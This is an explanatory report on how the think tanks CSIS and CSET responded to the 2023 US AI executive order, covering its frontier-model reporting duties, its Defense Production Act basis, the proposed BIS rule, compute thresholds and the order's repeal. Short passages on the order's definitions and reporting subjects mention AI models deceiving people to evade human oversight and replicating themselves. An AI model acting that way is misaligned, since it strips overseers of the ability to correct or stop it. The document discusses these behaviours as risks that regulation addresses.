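# CSIS and CSET on the 2023 US AI Executive Order and Its Repeal

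## What did the order require, and who are CSIS and CSET?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It has the force of law, but it can draw only on powers that Congress has granted, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. Biden's order covered civil rights, consumer protection, immigration and the government's own use of AI. It also required companies building the most powerful AI models to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found.

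Two Washington research centers, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), began commenting on the order soon after Biden signed it. Both advise policymakers on technology and national security, so the order's security and competitiveness provisions were natural subjects for them. Those provisions covered biological and cyber threats, foreign use of American cloud computing, skilled immigration, innovation and US leadership. It is less clear how far either center defended the order's frontier-safety provisions, which applied to the most capable models: the reporting requirement, the computing-power threshold that triggered it, and the guidance on adversarial testing.

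### Which models the order covered

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The frontier-safety provisions take up only a few of those pages and depend on the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in section 3(k).

To fit the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its training data instead of relying on human labels. It also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and be useful across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

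Section 3(k) then gives three examples of such dangerous ability:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software weaknesses across many targets;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or obscuring what is happening.

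The first two risks, weapons and hacking, are familiar security concerns about what people might do with a tool. The third could mean either that a person uses the model to evade human oversight or that the model itself evades it. The second reading describes loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight in a way that people cannot readily correct or stop. On that reading, the order's legal definition covered loss of control, though it did not use the phrase.

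Technical safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. A chatbot trained to refuse questions about pathogens was still a dual-use foundation model if it had the underlying ability.

### Guidance on red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. Section 3(d) of the order defines it as a structured effort to find flaws, such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and risks of misuse, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer.

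In section 4.1, Biden directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, to write guidance. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to issue guidelines and procedures enabling developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, to run red-team tests. These guidelines did not have to cover AI used as a component of national security systems. NIST also had to help provide testing environments, write a generative AI companion to its existing AI Risk Management Framework (a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI), and start work on benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities, focusing on cybersecurity and biosecurity.

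The order also required the Department of Energy, on the same timetable, to build tools to evaluate whether AI systems produce outputs that pose nuclear, chemical, biological, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats, and to develop guardrails against them.

Section 4.1 covered how to test but did not require private companies to test anything. Their legal duties began in the next section, which required them to hand over any test results they had.

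### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting requirement. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, and critics disputed whether it stretched that far; Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finished it. Companies developing dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to develop them, had to keep the government informed on an ongoing basis about:

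- their current and planned training of such models, including the physical and digital security protecting the training process;
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which amount to the model itself), and how the company guarded them;
- how the models had performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as fixing problems that the tests exposed.

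Because NIST's guidance did not yet exist, the order listed subjects to cover in the meantime. Companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities, could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or could replicate or spread itself. The last subject again goes beyond ordinary misuse, since a system that copies itself is hard to shut down. The requirement covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no test on self-replication had no result to report.

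Separately, any company, other organization or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This applied whether or not the owner was training a model of its own.

Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce was to define which models and clusters the requirement would cover, and update that definition regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary issued a definition, interim thresholds applied, based on operations, meaning single arithmetic steps on numbers.

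| Item | Interim threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| AI model of any kind | More than 10^26 operations used in training |
| AI model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations used in training |
| Computing cluster | Machines in one datacenter, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training |

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster just large enough to count would need about eleven and a half days at its theoretical maximum to perform that many operations. The interim rule also replaced Section 3(k)'s test, which is based on what a model can do, with thresholds based on how much computation went into it. While those thresholds applied, a dangerous model that fell below them was not subject to the requirement.

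Biden also told Commerce, in subsections 4.2(c) and (d), to propose regulations for American cloud-computing companies. The companies would have to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, and to make sure that foreign resellers verified the identity of their foreign customers. These rules rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that dated from 2015. They belong with the security and competitiveness provisions, but they are in the same section as the reporting requirement and use the same 10^26 figure, so a commentator who praised "section 4.2" could have meant either.

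### Disclosure without licensing

The reporting requirement in Section 4.2 was only a duty to disclose. The section did not require a license to train a model, a minimum test score or a waiting period before release, and it did not let Commerce halt a project because of what a company reported. Under this section, a developer could tell the government that its model had done badly in red-teaming and start selling it the next day.

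Biden left open the possibility of further regulation. Section 4.4 asked the Secretary of Homeland Security for a report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, with recommendations for regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication or use of risky models. The request itself imposed no rules. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a blog post on section 4, reflected this uncertainty when it described section 4.2 as an effort "to monitor and (possibly) regulate" these models.

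Wanting the government to receive information about powerful models is a fairly modest position. Someone could favor all of section 4.2 and still oppose licensing, which would let the government decide which models may exist.

### When and how the order ended

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's executive orders and memoranda. Executive Order 14110 is item (ggg) on the list. The opening section gives reasons for the list as a whole, citing diversity programs, border policy, climate policy and inflation, but gives none about AI. Section 3 directed the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review what agencies had done under all the cancelled orders.

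The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed three days later on 23 January, dealt specifically with AI. It directed the president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review all actions taken under "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance", as far as the law allowed. The order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two of its memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18.

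Order 14148 revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, but many accounts give the date as 23 January, partly because of the administration's own statements. A White House fact sheet issued on 23 January, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), lists the revocation among the things that "today's executive order" does. It also gives reasons, which the 20 January list did not: Biden's order had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and burdened companies in ways that threatened American leadership. Trump again attributed the revocation to the 23 January order, Order 14179, in an order of December 2025, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But the text of Order 14179 refers to the Biden order as already revoked, and Trump formally notified Congress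 that Order 14148 had revoked it. His letter of 17 March 2025 to the Speaker of the House, reproduced in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also confirms that the 2015 cyber emergency, on which the cloud-computing rules had rested, remained in effect.

The order had lasted a little under fifteen months. Because of the three-day gap, the date of a reaction matters. Anyone who commented on 21 or 22 January was responding to a line in a list, with no official argument about AI attached. From 23 January onward, commentators could respond to an official argument and try to influence a review.

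### The two centers

CSIS is a large, bipartisan, nonprofit policy research organization that has worked on foreign policy and national security since 1962. According to its *Financial Information* page, its money comes from individuals, private foundations, corporations and government agencies. CSIS's *Corporations* list for the year to September 2025 includes Amazon, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Qualcomm among the companies giving $250,000 or more, with Google and Microsoft one band lower and Meta and Nvidia below them. The governments of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are in the top band of CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* list. AI is one of many subjects CSIS studies, and its dedicated AI program, the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, opened in April 2023, about seven months before Biden signed the order. In its launch announcement,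 *Wadhwani Center for Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies* (2023), CSIS framed the program around technology's effects on US national security and named Gregory Allen as director. The government-technology news site MeriTalk reported that Romesh Wadhwani, a technology entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, committed $5 million as the founding gift. Aalok Mehta, who had worked on AI policy at Google and OpenAI, took over as director in November 2025.

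CSET is younger than CSIS and has a narrower focus. It opened in early 2019 within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service to study emerging technologies and their security implications, so its AI work is not confined to a separate program. Its first director was Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019) announced his appointment on behalf of CSET's main funder, Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. After Open Philanthropy added $42 million to its grant, CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. Smaller donors include the Hewlett Foundation, Google.org, the Musk Foundation and Microsoft. Dewey Murdick led the center while the order was in force, and Helen Toner succeeded him as interim executive director in September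 2025.

Neither center generally takes sides on a policy in its own name. In its standard publication notice, which appears, for example, in a report by Smith (2006), CSIS says that it "does not take specific policy positions" and that all views are the authors' own. CSIS also says on its *Ethics & Accountability* page that it does not lobby, but that it expects its scholars to develop policy prescriptions. CSET's *Funding Policy* similarly states, "We do not advocate for policies", but allows publications to include researchers' assessments of actions that would promote security interests.

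Given these policies, we would not expect CSIS to issue an institutional statement defending the reporting requirement. If none exists, we can infer little from that about what people at CSIS thought. Individual scholars are free to argue for a provision as strongly as they like, so their signed work is better evidence of their views, though it should not be read as the institution's position.

### The main documents

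The principal CSIS text is *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a short commentary by James Lewis, Emily Benson and Michael Frank. They wrote it within days of the signing, in the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit. Lewis directed the Strategic Technologies Program at CSIS and Benson its Project on Trade and Technology; only Frank belonged to the Wadhwani Center. The commentary quotes the order as requiring that companies "must share the results of all red-team safety tests", but Section 4.2 contains no such sentence. Its actual requirement is narrower, because it ties the results to NIST's guidance and, until that guidance existed, to the four named subjects.

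CSET published more than CSIS, and its publications vary more in standing. *The Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (Kinoshita, Koslosky and Baker, 2024) is a tracker that lists the provisions that carried deadlines, the agencies responsible for them and the due dates. It was last updated on 3 May 2024 and does not assess whether the tasks were good ideas.

CSET's blog series, *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, contains more opinion. The post on section 4 summarizes the section, then lists reactions that CSET warns come from internal discussions and "do not, necessarily, represent CSET's point of view as an organization". The third post, on biosecurity, explains the executive order's rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

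CSET comes closest to speaking as an institution in its comments to government agencies. *Comment on NIST RFI Related to the Executive Order Concerning Artificial Intelligence*, submitted in the center's own name on 2 February 2024, responds to NIST's request for public advice on carrying out its assignments under the order. It covers six topics, starting with red-teaming. The center also commented on a White House budget office draft about agencies' own use of AI, and on a proposed change to the rules for H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers. However, the agencies' questions shape these comments. NIST asked how to carry out its assignments, so a reply could give useful advice without addressing whether NIST should have them.

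### What counts as a defense

A writer can describe what a regulatory provision requires and of whom, endorse it as a good step while listing its faults, or argue that it should be kept because the government ought to have that power. In judging CSIS and CSET, only the last counts as a defense of the provision.

CSET's biosecurity post illustrates the difference between describing, endorsing and defending a requirement. Much of the post is description. Near the end, it warmly endorses a screening requirement for synthetic DNA ("particularly excited to see"), with the reservation that a rule tied to federal research funding will not reach a lone attacker who takes no federal money. It would be a defense if it also argued against someone who wanted the requirement gone.

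Advice on implementation is easier to mistake for endorsement. The CSET post on section 4 suggests that NIST needs more people and money for its new tasks. That suggestion alone does not endorse the order. It is reasonable to suspect that whoever wrote it wanted the tasks done, but a skeptic could make the same point to show that the order was unrealistic.

The absence of an argument for keeping the reporting requirement is more significant after the order's repeal on 20 January 2025 than before it. While the order was in force in 2023 and 2024, a sympathetic analyst had more reason to discuss how agencies should carry it out than to argue for keeping it. After the repeal, anyone at either center who thought the government should go on receiving these reports had an obvious occasion to write so.

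## Did the two centers support making AI developers report to the government?

In the week that Biden signed the order, people at both centers spoke favorably of the reporting requirement, but briefly and with reservations. They doubted that federal agencies had enough staff to do the work the order gave them, and they thought the White House had limited power to act without Congress. When the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, neither center appears to have commented on it.

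### The CSIS commentary

Lewis, Benson and Frank gave the reporting requirement one paragraph of their CSIS commentary. They wrote that the private sector "will claim" the reports would leak trade secrets, but they did not endorse this objection themselves. The concern is understandable, because a developer's training plans, security measures and test results would all be useful to a competitor.

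They themselves thought the requirement would lead developers to "consider more seriously the net effects of their products", but did not explain how. Presumably a company that has to show the government its test results has more reason to fix the problems those tests reveal. But the requirement could also encourage companies to test less, so that they have fewer awkward results to report.

The authors' main reservation was "mission creep", by which they meant that the Biden administration's economic security agenda was increasingly merging economic and trade policy with national security. They did not explicitly connect this to the reporting requirement, but the requirement fits the description, since Biden was using a defense law to get information from companies whose products were mostly commercial. Right after raising the concern, they softened it by writing that the approach "may prove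 prescient over time" in a more decentralized and digital world.

The paragraph is mildly supportive. It states the benefit directly but attributes the trade-secrets complaint to industry, and its concern about scope falls well short of opposition to the policy. However, the benefit it describes is better behavior by developers, which could happen even if no official read the reports. It does not argue that the government needed the information.

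They also wondered how the administration would enforce the order, and thought many of its changes would depend on cooperation from the large companies whose earlier voluntary commitments it built on. Early reactions from industry were mixed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the order "another critical step forward", while NetChoice, a technology trade group, called it a "red tape wishlist".

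### Helen Toner's case for a better-informed government

Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants, argued that the government needed information from AI developers. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023; TIME, 1 November), she explained the thinking behind the reporting requirement. She said a small number of companies were building very sophisticated systems and were in effect telling the government, "We don't know what our systems can do", and that the systems might be dangerous. She called this "kind of crazy". The government responded, she said, by requiring companies to tell it more, because "we have to be better informed".

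Toner was partly explaining the administration's reasoning, so not everything she said is her own position. But "kind of crazy" is a judgment that supports the requirement. Her argument also doesn't require agreement about how dangerous the models are. If the developers themselves are unsure, the government has a reason to ask what they know. Of the two centers' reactions that week, hers comes closest to defending the provision.

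But she told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed the required safety tests. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, however, had said on CNBC the day before that the reports would let her department judge whether companies' precautions were enough, and that it planned to hold them accountable. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expected the government to block a dangerous model's deployment or even order its deletion. He argued that the government could use the Defense Production Act to force companies to stop making things as well as to make them.

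The order's text supports Toner's reading, since the government would have needed to take a legal step beyond section 4.2 to intervene. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Army and Air Force, told Henshall that using the act against the developer of an unsafe model "would be a stretch" and might lead to a lawsuit.

Toner saw this gap as one of several places where the administration had reached the limits of executive power. She said the order was "putting the ball in Congress's court". In her view, the White House could produce only "a tentative initial version" of some measures, which Congress would have to reinforce, and the executive branch could not address other problems at all. She did not say what a law on reporting should contain.

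When she spoke, Toner was also on OpenAI's board, which she left later that month. The TIME article does not mention her board seat. OpenAI was one of the few companies the requirement was likely to affect, so she had both an inside view of a frontier developer and a stake in how the government treated it. Her remarks are hard to read as a defense of OpenAI's interests, since she spoke in favor of more scrutiny for companies like it. She was also giving a journalist her own views, not making a statement for CSET.

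Ben Buchanan, a former CSET senior fellow who had become the White House's special adviser on AI, gave a related explanation of why the government knew so little. He spoke for the administration in a December 2024 interview with Gregory Allen, which CSIS published as *International AI Policy* (2024). Buchanan said the Defense Department had funded much of the early work on nuclear technology, space, radar and the internet, and that this close link gave officials "the capacity to understand the technology". Private companies had paid for frontier AI, so officials no longer learned about it as the customer. On this account, a reporting requirement replaces knowledge that the government used to get by funding the work.

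### CSET's doubts about deadlines, money and staff

CSET staff had more practical reactions in a blog post on section 4, calling the order's timelines "really aggressive". They thought the administration had taken an important step by acting without waiting for Congress, but added, "If any of it gets done, it will be an accomplishment". Agencies might struggle to meet their deadlines, especially without additional funding. The post singled out NIST, a small agency with tasks in at least six of the order's provisions.

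The contributors wanted Commerce to ensure that whichever office received the reports was "properly resourced to evaluate" them. A report on how a company guards its model weights, or on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, is of little use to an office with nobody qualified to judge it. If Toner's case for the requirement was that the government should be better informed, collecting reports that officials could not assess would not achieve that aim.

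The post's contributors criticized the compute threshold that would determine which models had to report, but their criticism assumed that Commerce would keep refining the threshold. The post did not oppose the reporting requirement or ask Commerce to drop or delay it.

By the administration's count, the worry about deadlines was too pessimistic. Buchanan told Allen in December 2024, "We did 100 percent of those deliverables on time". He had helped run the effort, so he was not a neutral judge, and finishing a task on time does not show that an agency did it well. But the dates for the reporting requirement support his claim.

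### From a survey to a proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The department's 90-day deadline was two days later. Raimondo had announced the plan at a Hoover Institution event. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the survey was to cover large training projects and the safety testing of AI products.

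A single survey could not satisfy an order that called for information "on an ongoing basis". On 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the signing, BIS published a proposed rule to make the reporting permanent. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) set out this procedure:

1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months.
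2. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. Any further questions, to clarify an answer, would carry a seven-day deadline.
4. A company that had reported once and then had nothing new would have to confirm this each quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it could stop.

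BIS would have to ask about the subjects listed in the order, but its questions "may not be limited to" these. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) thought this open-ended wording mattered more than the paperwork. BIS could change its questions as the technology changed, and a company that refused to answer could face civil and criminal penalties. Under the earlier voluntary commitments, companies could decide what to share and when.

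BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the proposed rule's thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies reported, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. BIS kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for models but proposed to raise the networking speed that defined a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.

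The proposal did little to settle the doubts that people at CSET had raised. Toner had called the consequence of a failed test "totally unclear", and the proposal included no procedure for dealing with a company whose model did badly. BIS wrote that the results would help it decide whether to invest in the defense industry, partly to counteract any dangerous capabilities that developers found, but it claimed no power to delay or block a model. The notice also estimated the companies' workload, but not how many staff BIS would need to read their answers.

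BIS had some experience surveying industries, but little with the AI industry. Baker (2021) found in the CSET policy brief *A DPA for the 21st Century* that the bureau had last published an assessment of the American AI industry in 1994. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether BIS staff made good use of the January 2024 survey, because the bureau treats the answers as confidential.

### Could the president compel the reports?

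Lewis, Benson and Frank warned that executive orders "are limited to authorities Congress has already approved". They were describing a general limit on what Biden could do about AI, and their main example was privacy, where they expected little progress without legislation. They mentioned that the reporting requirement was based on the Defense Production Act but did not say whether the act was a sound basis for it.

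Others raised that question almost at once. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, an alert for the law firm's clients, noted that executive orders usually direct government officials, but this one also placed obligations on private companies. It left open whether the act gave Biden the power to do that. Blanchard told Henshall that using the act to require disclosure was already "very aggressive", though he doubted that companies cooperating voluntarily with the government would sue.

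The act has three main parts still in force. Title I lets the president put defense contracts ahead of other business and allocate scarce materials. Title III offers loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand production. Title VII contains supporting powers, including section 705, on which BIS based its rule. Section 705 lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person, as necessary or appropriate "to the enforcement or the administration of" the act. That power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

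CSET had published an analysis of this power two years before the order. In it, Jamie Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, wrote that section 705 was "clearly written and the authority it presents is strong". He thought the government could use it to learn about AI research and to forecast "pending breakout moments", and he suggested that the act's value for AI might lie partly in "the authority to determine what is occurring in industry and academia".

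Baker also predicted "challenge and controversy" if the government used section 705 on commercial AI companies and social media firms, many of which had never been part of the defense industry. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar objection in 1992, cautioning that using the section in peacetime "would intrude inappropriately" in the lives of people who owned and worked in American businesses. Although Baker thought the legal power was strong, he wanted the country to debate two questions before an emergency forced a decision: what safeguards companies should have, and how far, "if at all", the government should inquire into private AI research.

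#### The objection

Ashley Mehra (2025), then a law student at Yale, made the most developed case against Biden's use of the act in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. She accepted that section 705 was broadly worded. But she argued that the president may use it only to enforce or administer the act, which exists to make sure that the country has the goods and services it needs for national defense. Congress defined "national defense" with a list that includes military and energy production, homeland security and critical infrastructure. Reports on AI models would therefore be lawful only if they served something on that list.

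Mehra thought this link was missing. Presidents had generally used the act to meet tangible needs, such as minerals for weapons during the Cold War or vaccines and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, but AI was not in short supply. The order's stated concerns included ethical development, discrimination and displaced workers, and the information it required seemed to her more useful for designing future regulation than for producing anything for defense.

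She also expected judges to be skeptical. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a case over President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court had shown it would not simply accept a president's view of his own powers. More recently, the Court had developed the "major questions" doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a vague statute as granting power over matters of great economic or political significance. In a 1990s procurement case, a federal appeals court had required a clear connection, or "nexus", between an executive order and the purposes of the statute behind it.

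#### The reply

Bullock had answered an earlier version of this objection in October 2024. He argued that nothing in the act limits section 705 to one-off surveys, even though BIS had mostly used it that way, and that Congress had repeatedly widened the definition of national defense. Presidents of both parties had used the act for purposes far from weapons production, including natural gas supplies during California's energy crisis of 2000–2001. He cited Baker's view that the authority was strong. Bullock thought critics could reasonably call the reporting requirement bad policy but would find it much harder to show that it was illegal.

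By then BIS had made its own argument for a connection to defense in the September 2024 notice. It wrote that manufacturers were already putting AI into military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software, and would need the most advanced models to stay competitive. BIS argued that the government therefore had to know who was building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. It said the government also had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

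This argument answers much of Mehra's objection. The concerns about ethics and workers that she quoted come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 had its own stated purpose, the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense, and its reporting requirements covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, not discrimination. Her claim that compliance would be economically significant also looks doubtful. Even at $400 an hour, BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours would cost the whole industry $2 million a year, though this excludes the product delays she feared.

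Mehra thought courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a defense against foreign adversaries. So she objected mainly to Biden's reasons for requiring disclosure and to how much he required. The available evidence suggests that the reporting requirement had a fair chance of surviving a lawsuit, but a judge could have found its link to defense production too loose.

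The legal defense had the drawback of departing from Toner's argument that the government should know about systems whose makers thought they might be dangerous. To fit the act, BIS had to present the same reports largely as a survey of military suppliers, and it cited the act's finding that the competitiveness of American industry affects national defense. This justification comes close to what the CSIS authors had called "mission creep".

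Republicans had objected to Biden's use of the act, but in February 2026 a Republican administration's Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Hegseth was probably relying on the compulsory powers in Title I, which are far stronger than the information-gathering power that Republicans had called "overreach" under Biden. Rozenshtein thought Biden's precedent would make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

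### Who commented on the proposed rule

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, which it called an abuse of emergency powers that put "sensitive proprietary information at risk". The CSIS authors had predicted this trade-secrets objection, although here it came from an advocacy group. Anthropic and OpenAI did not object to mandatory reporting in principle. Bullock reported that Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions and secure handling of its answers, while OpenAI wanted limits on what information BIS could collect and how BIS could use it.

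Some commenters wanted the rule to go further. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, proposed fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees of AI companies and a registry of large collections of chips. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended a voluntary channel for staff and third parties. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, mainly questioned the use of computing power as the trigger.

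Searches turn up no comment on the proposed rule from CSIS or CSET, though one could still exist in the official docket, BIS-2024-0047. Not commenting would be normal for CSIS but is more surprising for CSET, whose staff had already advised BIS on export controls for advanced chips and on the rule for cloud-computing companies. However, the comment period lasted only 30 days, and a research center may miss a deadline for reasons unrelated to its views.

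### What CSET staff told BIS about cloud companies

The nearest thing to CSET advice to BIS on AI reporting is the comment on the cloud rule, which covered identity checks on foreign customers and reports on their training of large AI models. Two CSET analysts, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), submitted the comment on 29 April 2024, with the center listed as the responding organization.

The analysts supported the identity checks as "an important step" but advised BIS to delay the AI reporting until it had persuaded allied governments to adopt similar rules. Otherwise, they argued, foreign developers would move to cloud companies outside the United States, which would hurt American providers and leave the government knowing no more than before. Allies might also resent having information about their own companies' models sent to Washington.

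They also complained that BIS had not explained what threat the reporting was meant to address. A criminal did not need to train a new model on an American cloud, because cybercriminals had recently used Llama 2, which Meta had made freely available. If BIS was worried about misuse, it might do better to watch how people used models than how they trained them. The analysts asked BIS to explain the link between training and harm, and to say whether it had threats other than cyberattacks in mind.

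The comment does not establish CSET's view of the reporting requirement for American developers, because the cloud rule concerned foreign customers, who could take their business elsewhere much more easily than OpenAI or Google could leave the United States. Feldgoise and Dohmen were also open to AI reporting later, since they suggested that BIS build an online system that could eventually receive the AI reports. But their demand for a clear account of the threat applies to domestic developers too. The comment also shows that CSET staff were willing to tell BIS directly when they thought a reporting requirement was premature.

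### How the rule lapsed

By December 2024, Trump had won the election on a platform that promised to repeal the order. In his interview with Buchanan at CSIS, Allen asked which parts "absolutely" had to continue, without suggesting the reporting requirement or any other answer. Buchanan named broad aims, including infrastructure, talent and "making sure the systems are safe", and predicted more continuity than change.

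In October, Bullock had thought that reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration changed course. BIS had still not issued a final rule when Biden left office. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, Trump's freeze on new regulations paused the proposal on 20 January 2025, the day he revoked the order behind it. The advocacy group thought the rule was unlikely to survive in its current form because Republicans objected to the use of the Defense Production Act. The repeal left in place section 705 and President Obama's 2012 executive order delegating the survey power to Commerce. BIS could still have sent AI companies another survey, but it no longer had a presidential instruction to do so.

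## What did they think of the computing-power threshold?

CSET staff criticized the threshold soon after the signing, but they wanted Commerce to keep it and add other tests. CSIS did not discuss the threshold in its 2023 commentary and seems to have first examined it in 2026, more than a year after the repeal. By public estimates, no model released while the order was in force had used more than 10^26 operations in training, the level the order set. The figure has remained in use since the repeal, and legislators in California and New York have written it into law.

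### How to count training computation

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives the usual estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 6 trillion operations per token, and it reaches 10^26 operations after roughly 17 trillion tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent ones do, only the active parameters count.

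Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion to reach the threshold with the same model.

A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip while the order was in force. That is about 29 days on 100,000 chips or more than nine months on 10,000. The estimate assumes that the chips average 40% of their theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second, because chips in a large run are idle much of the time until data arrives. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on California's AI law, puts the cost of such a run in the high tens of millions of dollars.

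A cluster of 100,000 H100s also had roughly enough computing power to be reportable itself. Far smaller organizations could reach the lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, since 100 H100s could do that much computation in the same 29 days.

### CSET's criticism

CSET's contributors wrote in a post on section 4 that the reporting requirement would apply to "models beyond the current cutting edge", not to models above some level of risk. They knew of no company or model that met the threshold in late 2023, but they thought there were probably "risky" models that had used much less computation.

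They wanted Commerce to decide clearly what it was and was not looking for. They expected the answer to depend on "factors beyond compute thresholds alone", such as a model's performance on certain benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and how far it was integrated into society. A moderately capable model used in many hospitals or banks might qualify because of its integration, even if its benchmark scores were too low.

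The word "alone" suggests that they were asking to refine the threshold and keep computation as one factor among several. The change could have been substantial, since a rule based on risk might have covered many more companies than one based on 10^26 operations.

CSET had published a fuller discussion before the order, Toner and Fist's *Regulating the AI Frontier*. It summarized workshops that CSET held in the summer of 2023 with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, where Timothy Fist was a fellow. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI were technical contributors, and Toner sat on OpenAI's board, as disclosed in the post. Toner and Fist wrote for themselves, not for the other participants.

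They separated two meanings of "frontier AI": a model that can do more than earlier AI could, and any model above a certain level of risk. They thought the first was the more feasible basis for regulation, because it was so uncertain where advanced models were heading and the government needed to know more about it. By that standard, the order was aimed at roughly the right models. The later CSET post listed the same feature as a concern, so CSET staff do not seem to have had a settled view of which models the threshold should cover.

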